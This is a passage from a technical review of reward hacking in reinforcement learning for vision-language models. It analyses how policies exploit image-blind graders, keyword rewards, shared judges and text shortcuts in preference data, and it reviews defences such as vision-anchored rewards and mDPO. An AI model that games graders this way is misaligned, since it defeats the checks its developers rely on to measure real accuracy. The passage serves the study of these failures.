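- an answer that is overly safe and unhelpful compared with the reference
- an answer that aims to look safe instead of being correct

At least three of the five are about excessive caution, and none clearly covers a specific, helpful, false statement about the image. "A young woman on the right is holding a blue umbrella" isn't generic, a refusal or overly safe, so the oracle could reasonably label it clean. The drop from 42.6% to 25.5% therefore shows that R2 produced fewer useless answers, but not that it made the model's claims about images more accurate, and the umbrella example gives a reason to doubt that it did. The paired score does include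 grounding, but only as one of five criteria.

The evaluation of R2 is also somewhat circular, because R2 rewards words from a reference that Qwen3.5-397B wrote and the oracle compares answers with a reference from the same source. A policy that learned to imitate the style of those references would probably score higher under both.

This also makes the explanation for R3 less certain. Yao and colleagues think R3 encourages keyword stuffing, where a policy names objects to collect the evidence bonus. But if the oracle mostly detects needless refusals, R3 should reduce hacking, because its penalty term lowers their scores sharply. The refusal "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" loses 1.6 points because none of its content words would normally appear in a benign item's reference or object list. Perhaps the extra hacks are lists of objects that don't answer the question, but the mechanism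 is still a guess because the overall rate doesn't separate those lists from refusals.

### Three training algorithms under a deliberately bad reward

Yao and colleagues also compared GRPO with two alternatives. RLOO compares each answer with the average of the others without dividing by the standard deviation, and DAPO is a GRPO variant with a different cap on updates. The reward in this test, which had no access to the image or the risk label, gave +5 to one exact refusal sentence and −1 to almost everything else.

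| Reward hacking rate | 2B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% across sizes | 48–53% across sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% across sizes | 67–68% across sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 45.5% |

They recommend GRPO as the safest choice when the reward is unreliable. But GRPO may only have been slower to learn from the bad reward, since at 2B it was the slowest of the three to reach a high reward. It may also be slow to learn from a good reward, but this experiment did not include one for comparison.

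### A text task with an exact answer

There doesn't seem to be a direct replication yet. The closest later experiment is in text. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose true score a program can compute exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter model is asked to explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. The true score combines precision (the share of cited features that mattered) with recall (the share of features that mattered that the model cited). The score was 0.731 after fine-tuning, and training on the exact score for 150 steps raised it to an average of 0.871 over two runs.

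They then trained against degraded graders. One measured only recall, which led the model to cite more features. That grader's score ended at 0.974 while the true score fell to 0.692. R2's coverage term similarly measures how much of the reference the answer contains, regardless of what else the answer includes. R2 also subtracts 0.01 per word, but with a ten-word reference, going from four matches to five adds 0.22, so one lucky match offsets the penalty for about 22 words of padding. If R2's policies padded their answers with plausible words, the oracle's five signs of hacking might not have detected it.

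With an outcome-only grader, every answer soon got the decision right, so all the scores in a group were the same and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The true score drifted down only slightly, to 0.714, whereas R1 made answers clearly worse. One difference is that R1's length penalty keeps giving answers different scores after they all make the same decision, which fits the explanation that R1 was training its policies to be brief.

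Arunkumar and colleagues also tested a language model as the grader. That run ended at 0.865, level with the exact reward. When comparing two prepared explanations, this judge preferred the worse one 9% of the time, while the outcome-only grader did so about 50% of the time, no better than chance. This supports Yao and colleagues' general point that a grader's reliability matters more than how much it reads, but it is one run with one judge, and the judge had no image to look at. The loss also varied widely between set-ups. For a grader that could be satisfied by citing everything, it was about 0.22 in the original experiments and between 0.02 and 0.10 in the replications.

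### Does a judge that receives the image do better?

On charts, adding the judge to the answer-aware reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues compare this with the increase from keyword checking on safety questions and conclude that the reliability of the check determines whether visual evidence helps. But the two checks ran on different tasks, so a fair comparison would also need the judge on the safety questions and keyword checking on the charts. The task alone can make a large difference. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) kept the reward fixed and found that what a model learned depended on whether the questions required the image.

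A second problem with the chart result is that the same Qwen3-VL-235B graded answers in training and then served as the oracle. (In one appendix, Yao and colleagues write that the judge ran only at evaluation time, but their main text and reward definitions include it in chart training.) A policy that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would score higher when the same model evaluated it afterward. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) found a similar bias in image generation, where a judge built like the training reward measured a larger gain from reinforcement learning than people did.

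The drop from 10.0% to 8.5% is not large. Detecting it with two independent samples would take about 2,900 items in each, and Yao and colleagues don't give the size of the chart test set. In the more persuasive chart result, a reward that checked only the format rose 4.7-fold during training while accuracy rose 1.1-fold.

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Think with Structured Grounding*, provide better evidence for letting the judge see the image. Their 8-billion-parameter model writes down observations about a chart or table before answering, and a larger model checks each observation against the image. They trained the model with and without this check on the same tasks, then measured its accuracy on benchmarks that the training judge did not grade.

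| Reward | ChartQAPro | TableVQA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 78.5% |
| Correct answer | 47.3% | 60.2% |
| Correct answer and format | 52.3% | 82.9% |
| Correct answer, format and checked observations | 55.6% | 86.8% |

The check added 3.3 and 3.9 points. Accuracy can improve without better grounding, and the collapse to 60.2% under the answer-only reward suggests that training was rather unstable. Still, Yao and colleagues' chart experiment lacked this comparison.

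Elsewhere the results are mixed. *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) trained a model to spot fake faces, with a judge scoring whether its reasoning was anchored in the image. The judge made no useful difference on one test set, where the error was 0.273 with the judge and 0.270 without it. On a harder set, the model improved only with the judge. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) studied models that receive both sound and pictures and take a shortcut by relying on the wrong one. Rewards for attending to the right input, several of them scored by a judge, didn't remove the shortcut.

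Training with a judge that sees the image can also make a policy say less. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to write long captions, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring each caption from 0 to 10. The model invented fewer details, but its captions became much shorter and left out more of the picture. It omitted more when the judge had only the image than when the judge also had a reference caption. A more detailed reward, in which the judge listed differences between the caption and the reference and checked each one against the image, gave a better balance between invented and omitted details. Gemini also judged the evaluation, on 160 images with human-written captions, so the worry about shared judges applies here too.

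Penalizing answers that ignore the visual input can also make wrong answers score higher than correct ones. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, penalized correct answers that stayed the same after the video's frames were shuffled. As the penalty's weight rose from 0 to 1 to 2, the share of unchanged answers fell from 91% to 67% to 48%, and accuracy fell from 82% to 61% to 55%. Xu thinks most of the lost accuracy came from guessing. But at a weight of 1, a correct answer that survives shuffling scores 0, while a wrong answer in the right format scores 0.1. The model therefore scores higher by giving a wrong answer to a question that doesn't depend on frame order, such as what color a car is.

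## Does rewarding only the final answer weaken the use of the image?

Rewarding only the final answer can weaken a model's use of the image, but doesn't always. With the same algorithm and the same kind of reward, answer-only training has made some models worse at finding things in an image and others much better. The main difference seems to be whether a model could answer the training questions without the image.

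In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the grader cannot see the image but has an answer key. If the key is accurate, it has different answers for images that require different answers, so a policy that misreads an X-ray loses the reward.

The wording of a question can reveal the answer. Suppose a question reads, "This CT scan of a heavy smoker shows a spiky mass in the right upper lung. What is the most likely diagnosis?" A policy with some medical knowledge can answer "lung cancer" and earn the reward without using the scan.

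If some of the policy's attempts at a question rely on the image and others only on the wording, GRPO shifts the policy toward whichever kind is right more often.

| Right when using the image | Right when using only the wording | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 30% | Strong push toward the image |
| 85% | 85% | No push either way |
| 60% | 75% | Push away from the image |

Real attempts mix the two, but the last row shows how an accurate answer key could make a policy use the image less. This requires a policy that reads images poorly and questions that can often be answered correctly without the image.

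### Changing the image behind the question

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) looked for this effect in medicine by testing three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original model, one trained with RLVR on text-only medical exam questions, and one trained with RLVR on figures from medical papers and questions about them. The two trained versions came from *MedVLThinker* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

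Zafar and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of four sets: PathVQA (pathology slides), PMC-VQA (figures from papers), and SLAKE and VQA-RAD (both mostly radiology). Each model answered every question with the right image, with a plain gray image, and with a random image from elsewhere in the same set. They then computed four measures:

- **Visual Reliance Score:** accuracy with the right image minus accuracy with the shuffled image.
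- **Blank Drop:** accuracy with the right image minus accuracy with the gray image.
- **Image Sensitivity:** the share of questions on which the answer changes when the image is shuffled.
- **Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate:** the share of responses that contain a visual claim and whose answer stays the same when the image is shuffled.

A response contains a visual claim if its reasoning uses words like "visible", "left" or "irregular" to add something that the question didn't mention.

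| Average over four sets | Original | Text-only RLVR | Image-text RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Visual Reliance Score | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| Blank Drop | 0.130 | 0.115 | 0.125 |
| Image Sensitivity | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Responses with a visual claim | 68% | 74% | 70% |
| Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate | 38% | 40% | 43% |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that RLVR improves accuracy while weakening grounding. They stress that Image Sensitivity fell from 48.2% to 39.8%, and that the text-only model scored 63% on VQA-RAD with the right images and 51% with gray ones. The model therefore kept 81% of its accuracy without visual information.

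One of their examples points the other way. They asked "Is the liver normal?" and replaced the abdominal CT scan with a chest X-ray. The image-text model replied that it couldn't tell from a chest X-ray. The text-only model also noted that a chest X-ray gives a poor view of the liver, but then called the liver normal.

### What a perfect reader would score

A model can use the image and still have low Image Sensitivity. Suppose 60% of the right answers in a yes/no set are "yes". If a model that always answers correctly gets a random second image, the right answer is "yes" for both images 36% of the time and "no" for both 16% of the time. The model repeats its answer on 52% of pairs, so its Image Sensitivity is only 48%.

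| Policy on this set | Accuracy | Visual Reliance Score | Image Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 60% | 0 | 0% |
| Answers "yes" to the brighter half of the images | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Reads 80% of images correctly | 80% | 0.29 | 49% |
| Reads every image correctly | 100% | 0.48 | 48% |

The second row assumes that brightness is unrelated to the right answer. The policy that responds to brightness has the highest sensitivity but gets no useful information from the image. A fall in sensitivity could therefore mean that a model has started to ignore images, or that irrelevant features of the image now change its answer less often.

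VQA-RAD may be an example of the second. After image-text training, Image Sensitivity on VQA-RAD fell from 43% to 29%, but the Visual Reliance Score rose from 0.09 to 0.17. Zafar and colleagues suggest that better text shortcuts could produce that rise. Shortcuts alone couldn't, because a model that ignores the image gives the same answer in both conditions and scores zero. If the rise is real, the trained model changed its answer less often, but when it did, the right image helped more.

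The Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate has the same problem. If the perfect reader made a visual claim in 70% of its responses, its rate would be about 36%, close to the observed 38% to 43%, even though every claim was true. The measure also adds little to Image Sensitivity, because the image-text model kept its answer about as often on questions where it made a visual claim (60.9%) as on all questions (60.2%). Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a summary by the same researchers, describes 38% to 43% of the claims as hallucinated, but those figures are shares of all responses.

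The 81% figure needs a comparison too. The original model scored 54% on VQA-RAD with the right images and 44% with gray ones, so it also kept 81%. Text-only training didn't create this pattern. The percentage also gives credit for guessing, which Ye and colleagues correct for with

corrected retention = (accuracy without the image − chance) / (accuracy with the image − chance).

If all the VQA-RAD questions were yes/no, with chance at 50%, the text-only model's retention would be 1/13, or about 8%. The correction can also separate benchmarks with similar uncorrected retention. Ye and colleagues found that an untrained 3-billion-parameter model kept 83% of its accuracy on BLINK and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. After correction, these figures fell to 27% and 66%.

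### How much 400 questions can show

The fall in Image Sensitivity is the best supported of these results. It is about 2.4 standard errors if the two models' results are independent, and sensitivity fell on all four question sets. Accuracy rose by only nine questions out of 400, and the changes in the Visual Reliance Score and Blank Drop could easily be due to chance.

On PathVQA, the text-only model did better with shuffled images (65%) than with the correct ones (56%). But the 95% interval for its Visual Reliance Score runs from −0.21 to 0.05, and the intervals for the other two models also include zero. This lack of significance is weak evidence of text shortcuts, because the image-text model's interval extends to 0.16, which is higher than that model's average score over all four datasets. Zafar and colleagues treat it as strong evidence.

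Huang and colleagues had already tested the same models on much larger sets of questions, with different results.

| Accuracy | Original | Text-only RLVR | Image-text RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD, 100 questions | 54% | 63% | 63% |
| VQA-RAD, Huang and colleagues | 68.8% | 64.7% | 63.5% |
| Four sets, 400 questions | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Four sets, Huang and colleagues | 62.3% | 62.0% | 60.6% |

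Prompt differences may explain part of this. But in the larger test, image-text training lowered average accuracy on these four sets, so it's doubtful that accuracy rose while grounding fell.

The best evidence for text shortcuts comes from PMC-VQA. After the image-text model trained on PMC-VQA's training questions, its accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with the right images and from 29% to 48% with gray images. The Visual Reliance Score fell from 0.25 to 0.13. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions from figure captions, and the model may have learned patterns in how GPT-3.5 wrote them.

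That fall doesn't necessarily mean the model became worse at reading images. Suppose the image settles a share s of the questions and the model answers the rest as well as it does with a shuffled image:

accuracy with the right image = s + (1 − s) × accuracy with a shuffled image.

For the original model, 0.50 = s + (1 − s) × 0.25, so s is one third. Training raised accuracy with shuffled images to 44%. If s had stayed at one third, accuracy with the right images would have been about 63%, and the Visual Reliance Score would have fallen to 0.19 even though the model had lost no visual ability. The model scored 57%, so it may have lost some visual ability, but with 100 questions the shortfall is only about one standard error.

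### Training without images is a different experiment

The text-only model received no images during reinforcement learning, so the training could change its use of images only as a side effect. The image-text model received images, but its grader didn't. Only the image-text model can therefore be used to test how an image-blind grader affects a policy that has access to the image.

Comparing the text-only and image-text models doesn't isolate the effect of images either, because their training questions also differed. Huang and colleagues trained the text-only model for five passes over 16,512 exam questions, and the image-text model for one pass over 115,456 questions written by GPT-3.5. On six medical benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter text-only model averaged 54.9% and the image-text model 53.7%, compared with 53.5% before training. They think the text questions were better.

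The averages also combine very different results from individual datasets. For the 3-billion-parameter model, image-text training raised accuracy on SLAKE from 61.3% to 75.6%, while text-only training raised it to only 63.4%. On PathVQA, image-text training lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 51.6%, and text-only training left it almost unchanged.

In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison. They trained models on the same geometry problems with the right images, blank images or random images. In a fourth condition, they kept the right images but removed the problem text. They then tested every model on four mathematics benchmarks with the images intact.

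| Average accuracy | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| Trained with the right images | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| Trained with blank images | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Trained with random images | 42.5% | 54.2% |
| Trained with the problem text removed | 42.3% | 53.5% |

Training with blank images produced about half of the gain from ordinary training at 3B and 86% of it at 7B. Ye and colleagues got similar figures in separate experiments on the same dataset, Geometry3K, with 52% at 3B and 78% at 7B.

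A model can learn geometry without the diagrams because it can already solve some problems without them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the 7B model initially solved 9.7% of the problems with blank images, through lucky guesses or because the text gave enough information. The reward reinforced those attempts, some of which contained sound reasoning. On questions where the original 3B model had already given a readable answer, Ye and colleagues found that training on gray images still produced 51% of the ordinary gain, so the gain doesn't come only from learning the answer format.

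Zhang and colleagues' tests with blank images don't support their conclusion that reinforcement learning makes models rely more on text. Removing the images lowered the 7B model's score by 21.7 points before training, 22.8 points after ordinary RLVR and 21.6 points after training on blank images. For the 3B model, the drop grew from 15.9 to 18.6 points after ordinary RLVR. All the models still used images at test time. The experiment does show that much of the improvement didn't come from the training images.

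On MathVerse, the 7B model's accuracy rose by 5.0 points on questions where the text contains most of the information, but by only 0.8 points on "vision intensive" questions and 1.7 points on "vision dominant" ones. This suggests that the model became better at reasoning and only slightly better at reading diagrams.

### Visual forgetting in long reasoning

Long reasoning might also weaken the influence of the image. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested three vision-language models trained to reason before answering. They interrupted the reasoning at various points to make the models answer immediately. As the models reasoned longer, accuracy rose at first and then leveled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy ended more than 2 points below its peak.

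Tian and colleagues then had GPT-5 classify the mistakes of one of the models, Vision-R1. About 55% were errors of perception, such as misreading a chart, and 33% were errors of logic. Interrupting the model earlier often gave the right answer, but they count an error as recoverable if any earlier interruption succeeds, a measure they acknowledge is loose. A model that guessed at random at each of five interruptions would get a four-option question right at least once 76% of the time.

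Tian and colleagues plot an example in which the share of attention going to the image falls to almost nothing as the reasoning gets longer. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) also reports this decay. Some decline is inevitable. If attention were spread evenly over 1,000 image tokens and all the text so far, the image's share would fall from 83% after 200 text tokens to 33% after 2,000. Better evidence of the underlying problem, which Tian and colleagues call visual forgetting, is that average accuracy rose by about 1.5 points when they inserted the image again at four places in the reasoning.

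These tests don't compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so they can't show that an answer-only reward causes visual forgetting. However, the reward doesn't discourage such forgetting as long as the final answer is right.

Tian and colleagues' remedy, VAPO (vision-anchored policy optimization), adds a reward for remembering what is in the image. Before training, GPT-5 looks at each image, without the question, and writes equal numbers of true and false claims about it. During training, the algorithm picks 20 random points in each attempt and checks whether the policy can judge one of the claims correctly at each point. The total reward for an attempt is

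R = accuracy reward + format reward + 0.1 × P,

where the last term applies only if the final answer is correct. P is the weighted share of claims judged correctly:

P = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ, with wₖ = exp(1.5 × position of point k),

where sₖ is 1 for a correct judgment and 0 otherwise, and the position runs from 0 at the start of the reasoning to 1 at the end. A claim at the very end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. Requiring a correct answer keeps the policy from earning this reward with trivially short reasoning.

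The extra term is small, but when every attempt at a question is correct and in the right format, the rewards differ only because of P, and GRPO magnifies those differences.

The 7B model trained with VAPO averaged 51.1% on six mathematics benchmarks and 63.1% on four general ones, compared with 49.1% and 59.9% for Vision-R1. The two models had different training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate VAPO's effect. A better test varied the number of claims from zero, which is ordinary GRPO, to 20. Average accuracy rose with the number of claims and leveled off near 20.

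VAPO's reward is still computed without the image during training, by comparing the policy's judgments with GPT-5's labels. If GPT-5 misread an image, the policy is rewarded for agreeing with the mistake. A policy that always answers "true" gets half the claims right, but one that judges claims by how plausible they sound might get more than half right without using the image.

### When answer-only training improves perception

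Several studies have found that rewarding only correct answers can improve the use of images. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) compared released models on geometry problems and on separate questions about what each diagram showed, such as which angle measures 50 degrees. All the models trained with reinforcement learning did better on these questions than the models they started from. Models given supervised fine-tuning on text alone also improved, which Chung and colleagues partly attribute to a habit of rechecking first impressions. Better scores on perception questions therefore don't prove that a model learned from images.

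*Perception-R1* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about geometry training after finding no significant change in perception. However, only six cases changed in one of its two tests, five in one direction and one in the other, so that test could easily have missed a real effect. The paper also reports that about 70% of one trained model's remaining failures were perception errors, and *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports 67% for GRPO-trained models. These high shares don't mean that training harmed perception. If a model makes 50 perception errors and 50 logic errors, and training fixes 30 of the logic errors, the perception share rises from 50% to 71% with no change in how well the model sees.

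Stronger evidence comes from models that must act on what they see. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model in four simulated environments, including a sliding-box puzzle and a search for objects in 3D rooms. The reward depended mainly on completing the task. Afterward, the model scored up to about 11 percentage points higher on separate questions about images from those environments, such as how many boxes were visible. Supervised fine-tuning on expert examples didn't produce this gain.

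To find out what had changed, they trained small classifiers to predict the answers from the model's internal activations. The classifiers' accuracy hardly changed at the output of the image encoder but rose inside the language model, from 48% to 64% at a middle layer in the puzzle. Apparently, the encoder provided no more information than before, but the language model used that information better. Artificially increasing the original model's attention to the image reproduced part of the gain.

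In the most informative experiment, Ye and colleagues made the image necessary. They generated plots of labeled points and asked questions such as, "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" Each plot had a twin, and in many pairs the same question had a different answer for each plot, so a model that ignored the images couldn't get both right. The reward checked only the answer and its format.

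| Accuracy at finding the right point and reading its coordinate, 7B | |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.5% |
| After 30 steps with the right images | 74.0% |
| After 100 steps with the right images | 87.5% |
| After 100 steps, tested with gray images | 0% |

These tests used 20-point plots, while training used 8 or 12 points. In all four repetitions, models trained on gray images for 30 steps gained essentially nothing. The encoder was frozen throughout, so the language model must have learned to use the encoder's output better.

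In another condition, Ye and colleagues kept the images and the same grader but added captions from which the model could work out the training answers without the images. The reward still reached nearly its maximum, but the gain on the 20-point plots fell from 32 points to 12.

Ye and colleagues also found the clearest case of harm. In two 400-step runs, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on ordinary geometry problems with the right images. Its benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%. But on paired plots that asked for the coordinates of a named point, the share of pairs it got completely right fell in both runs, from 45.5% to about 41%, after a small initial rise. These runs also trained the image encoder and differed from the shorter runs in other ways, so the cause is uncertain. An ordinary run with a 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on the same test, so the decline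 isn't inevitable.

Even when a question can't be answered without the image, GRPO can't reinforce a correct answer that the policy never produces. *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (2026) finds the same limit in medical imaging. Reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable on questions they could already answer in some attempts, while supervised fine-tuning extended the range of questions they could answer at all.

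Medical training sets could be screened for both difficulty and whether the questions require the image. Huang and colleagues removed questions that a small model answered too easily or never answered correctly in 16 attempts, but they didn't remove questions that the model could answer without the image. Ye and colleagues measured both conditions by running 16 attempts with the image and 16 without it, and only 0.3% of the attempts without the image succeeded on their plots. It may be enough for only some of the training questions to meet both conditions. When one third of the training questions were plots and the rest were ordinary, the model got more than 80% of the full gain on the 20-point plots and kept its accuracy on ordinary questions.

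## Do reward models that receive the image use it?

An answer key works only for questions with a short, known answer. For captions, conversations and other open-ended answers, developers often train a reward model that receives both the image and the text. But these models often get most of their accuracy from the text. In several tests, removing the image lowered their accuracy by only a few points, because the wording alone was usually enough to predict which answer people had preferred.

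### Learning a score from pairs

The training data consist of pairs of answers to the same question about the same image, with a label for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into scores by assuming that

probability that answer a beats answer b = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

and r is the reward model's score. Training minimizes

loss = −log σ(r(image, question, preferred answer) − r(image, question, rejected answer)).

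The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the two answers tie, and 2.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points lower.

The reward model is usually a modified vision-language model. In *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the next-token prediction layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with one that outputs a single number after the last token of the answer. They kept the image encoder frozen and trained the rest on about 190,000 comparisons, about 70% of which included images.

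Both answers in a pair come with the same image, so the reward model can only use the image to tell them apart by comparing it with what each answer claims. The model can detect differences in length or style from the text alone, and using those lowers the loss just as much.

### How the text gives the answer away

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on each of three preference datasets (VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V) with the images removed, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

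| | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is the longer one | 59.8% | 31.5% | 67.8% |
| Accuracy of a reward model without images | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

A rule based only on length would be right at most about 69% of the time, so the models must have used other cues. When Li and colleagues resampled the test sets so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, accuracy fell only slightly.

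In POVID, the clue is that the rejected answers often describe things the question didn't ask about, because they were made by inserting errors into good answers. Suppose the question is "Is the heart enlarged?" and the two answers are "No, the heart is normal in size" and "Yes, the heart is enlarged, and there is a pacemaker on the left." The irrelevant mention of a pacemaker identifies the second answer as the rejected one, whatever the X-ray shows.

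Differences between authors cause similar trouble. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, show that under idealized conditions, the best score for an answer is, up to scaling and a constant,

log(how often the answer occurs among preferred answers / how often it occurs among rejected ones).

When a reward model is trained to prefer one group of captions to another, anything more common in one group affects the scores it gives, whether or not it has to do with truth. One reward model, trained to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images, got 36% on a benchmark where guessing would get about 50%. When used to choose among several captions, it picked ones with more invented content.

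Their alternative was to change one fact in a human caption, such as the color of a fence, and use the altered caption as the rejected answer. This keeps the author and style the same and mostly preserves the length, but it isn't a perfect control. About a third of the altered captions were slightly shorter. On the benchmark's safety questions, where length predicts the label, the resulting reward model scored 99.8% with a 2-billion-parameter base and 19% with an 8-billion-parameter one, whose preference about length had reversed. Some implausible edits may also be detectable, since few real captions mention a blue banana.

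### What happens on unfamiliar data

Li and colleagues also trained reward models with the images, using InternVL2-8B as the base, and tested each one on all three datasets. The models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID but 47.8% on one of the others, which is slightly worse than guessing.

They then removed the images at different stages and tested each model on its own dataset.

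| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% | – |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% | 1.2 points |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 1.4 points |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% | 2.8 points |

The last row is the most striking, because these models had images throughout training but did almost as well without them afterward. That doesn't prove they ignored the images. If the text and the image both point to the right answer, a model that uses both will do almost as well with only one. A better test would use pairs in which the text clues favor the wrong answer.

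Li and colleagues found such pairs with the text-only reward models. They split each unfamiliar test set into pairs that the text-only model ranked correctly and pairs that it ranked incorrectly, then defined

Shortcut-Failure Degradation = accuracy of the model with images on the first group − its accuracy on the second.

A model that doesn't depend on those text shortcuts should score near zero. The actual scores ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. For example, suppose the text-only model ranks 60% of pairs correctly and the model with images ranks 68.1% correctly. A gap of 39.5 points would then mean that the model with images is right on 84% of pairs where the text shortcuts work and 44% where they fail.

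Shortcuts probably don't explain the whole gap, because two models that reason well would also share errors on mislabeled pairs and on questions that depend on knowledge rather than the image. Still, an average gap this large is hard to explain if the models were mainly checking answers against the images.

### Giving more weight to pairs where the text fails

The remedy in *The Devil Is in the Details* uses the text-only model as a detector:

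1. Start with two identical reward models. One trains with the images and the other without.
2. For each training pair, compute both Bradley-Terry losses, L with the image and Lₜ without it.
3. Give the pair a weight of Lₜ / (L + Lₜ).
4. Multiply the first model's loss by this weight, treating the weight as a constant when computing the update.
5. Discard the text-only model after training.

| Pair | L | Lₜ | Weight |
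|---|---|---|---|
| The text gives the answer away | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Equally hard with and without the image | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| The text is misleading | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.80 |

This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell only from 91.4% to 90.2%. Shortcut-Failure Degradation fell in all six combinations of training and test data. Smaller models with 2 and 4 billion parameters also gained 6 to 7 points on unfamiliar data.

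The method can only emphasize useful pairs that are already in the dataset, and POVID has few pairs that a text-only model gets wrong. The higher accuracy also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the image, since the reweighted model might partly have switched to text clues that work across datasets.

*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on one preference dataset each, and some of those datasets contained no images. On Multimodal RewardBench, a general test of image-related judgments, several of the models trained only on text scored 70% to 71%, while the best model trained on an image dataset scored 69.8%. But on the hallucination questions of VL-RewardBench, which test whether a model can spot invented content, the models trained only on text scored 58% to 63%, compared with 78% to 96% for the three strongest image datasets. A high overall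 score on a multimodal benchmark may therefore be weak evidence that a reward model can catch an invented effusion.

### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the same kind of pairs but needs no separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss with an implicit reward in place of r:

implicit reward = β log(policy's probability of the answer / frozen copy's probability).

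If the implicit reward gap between two answers is the same for every image, DPO has shifted their log-odds by the same amount whatever the image, as training with an image-blind reward model would.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, used DPO to train Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. The version trained without images did about as well or slightly better on MMHalBench, a test of invented content. This shows that the images contributed little to what the model learned from DPO, a problem they call unconditional preference. It doesn't show that the trained model ignored images at test time.

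Their method, mDPO, adds a term that keeps the preferred answer y fixed and changes the image:

image term = −log σ(β log(π(y | full image) / π₀(y | full image)) − β log(π(y | crop) / π₀(y | crop))).

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the frozen copy, and the crop is a random piece covering less than 20% of the image. A preference about wording alone can't reduce this term, because the wording is the same on both sides. A third term keeps the preferred answer's probability from falling.

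| MMHalBench | Bunny 3B, score out of 6 | Bunny 3B, answers with invented content | LLaVA 7B, score out of 6 | LLaVA 7B, answers with invented content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.11 | 58% | 2.19 | 57% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 2.14 | 65% |
| mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 2.39 | 54% |

On another benchmark, Bunny's descriptions covered 67% of the annotated objects after mDPO, compared with 74% after DPO, so some of the improvement came from mentioning fewer of them.

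A policy could also reduce the image term without reading the image closely, by making specific statements less likely whenever most of the image is missing. For a chest X-ray, it wouldn't need to tell fluid from clear lung. Later methods use more demanding comparisons. *CounterVid* (2026) pairs a fixed answer with two videos that show the same scene but different actions. *HII-DPO* (2026) removes prominent objects from images to identify models that still describe what the rest of the scene suggests.

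Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PerPO*, describe the same failure as "image-unconditional reward hacking", but their solution has no term that compares images. They chose tasks with measurable answers, such as drawing a box around a named object. The policy produces 20 answers, and a program scores each one by its overlap with the correct box, defined as the shared area divided by the combined area. The loss is

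loss = −Σ wᵢⱼ log σ(β(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)), with wᵢⱼ = (sᵢ − sⱼ)^γ / Σ (s − s′)^γ.

The sums run over all pairs in which answer i scores higher than answer j. Here s is the overlap score and R is the log-ratio from DPO. With γ = 1 and three boxes that score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the pair made up of the best and worst boxes gets half the total weight.

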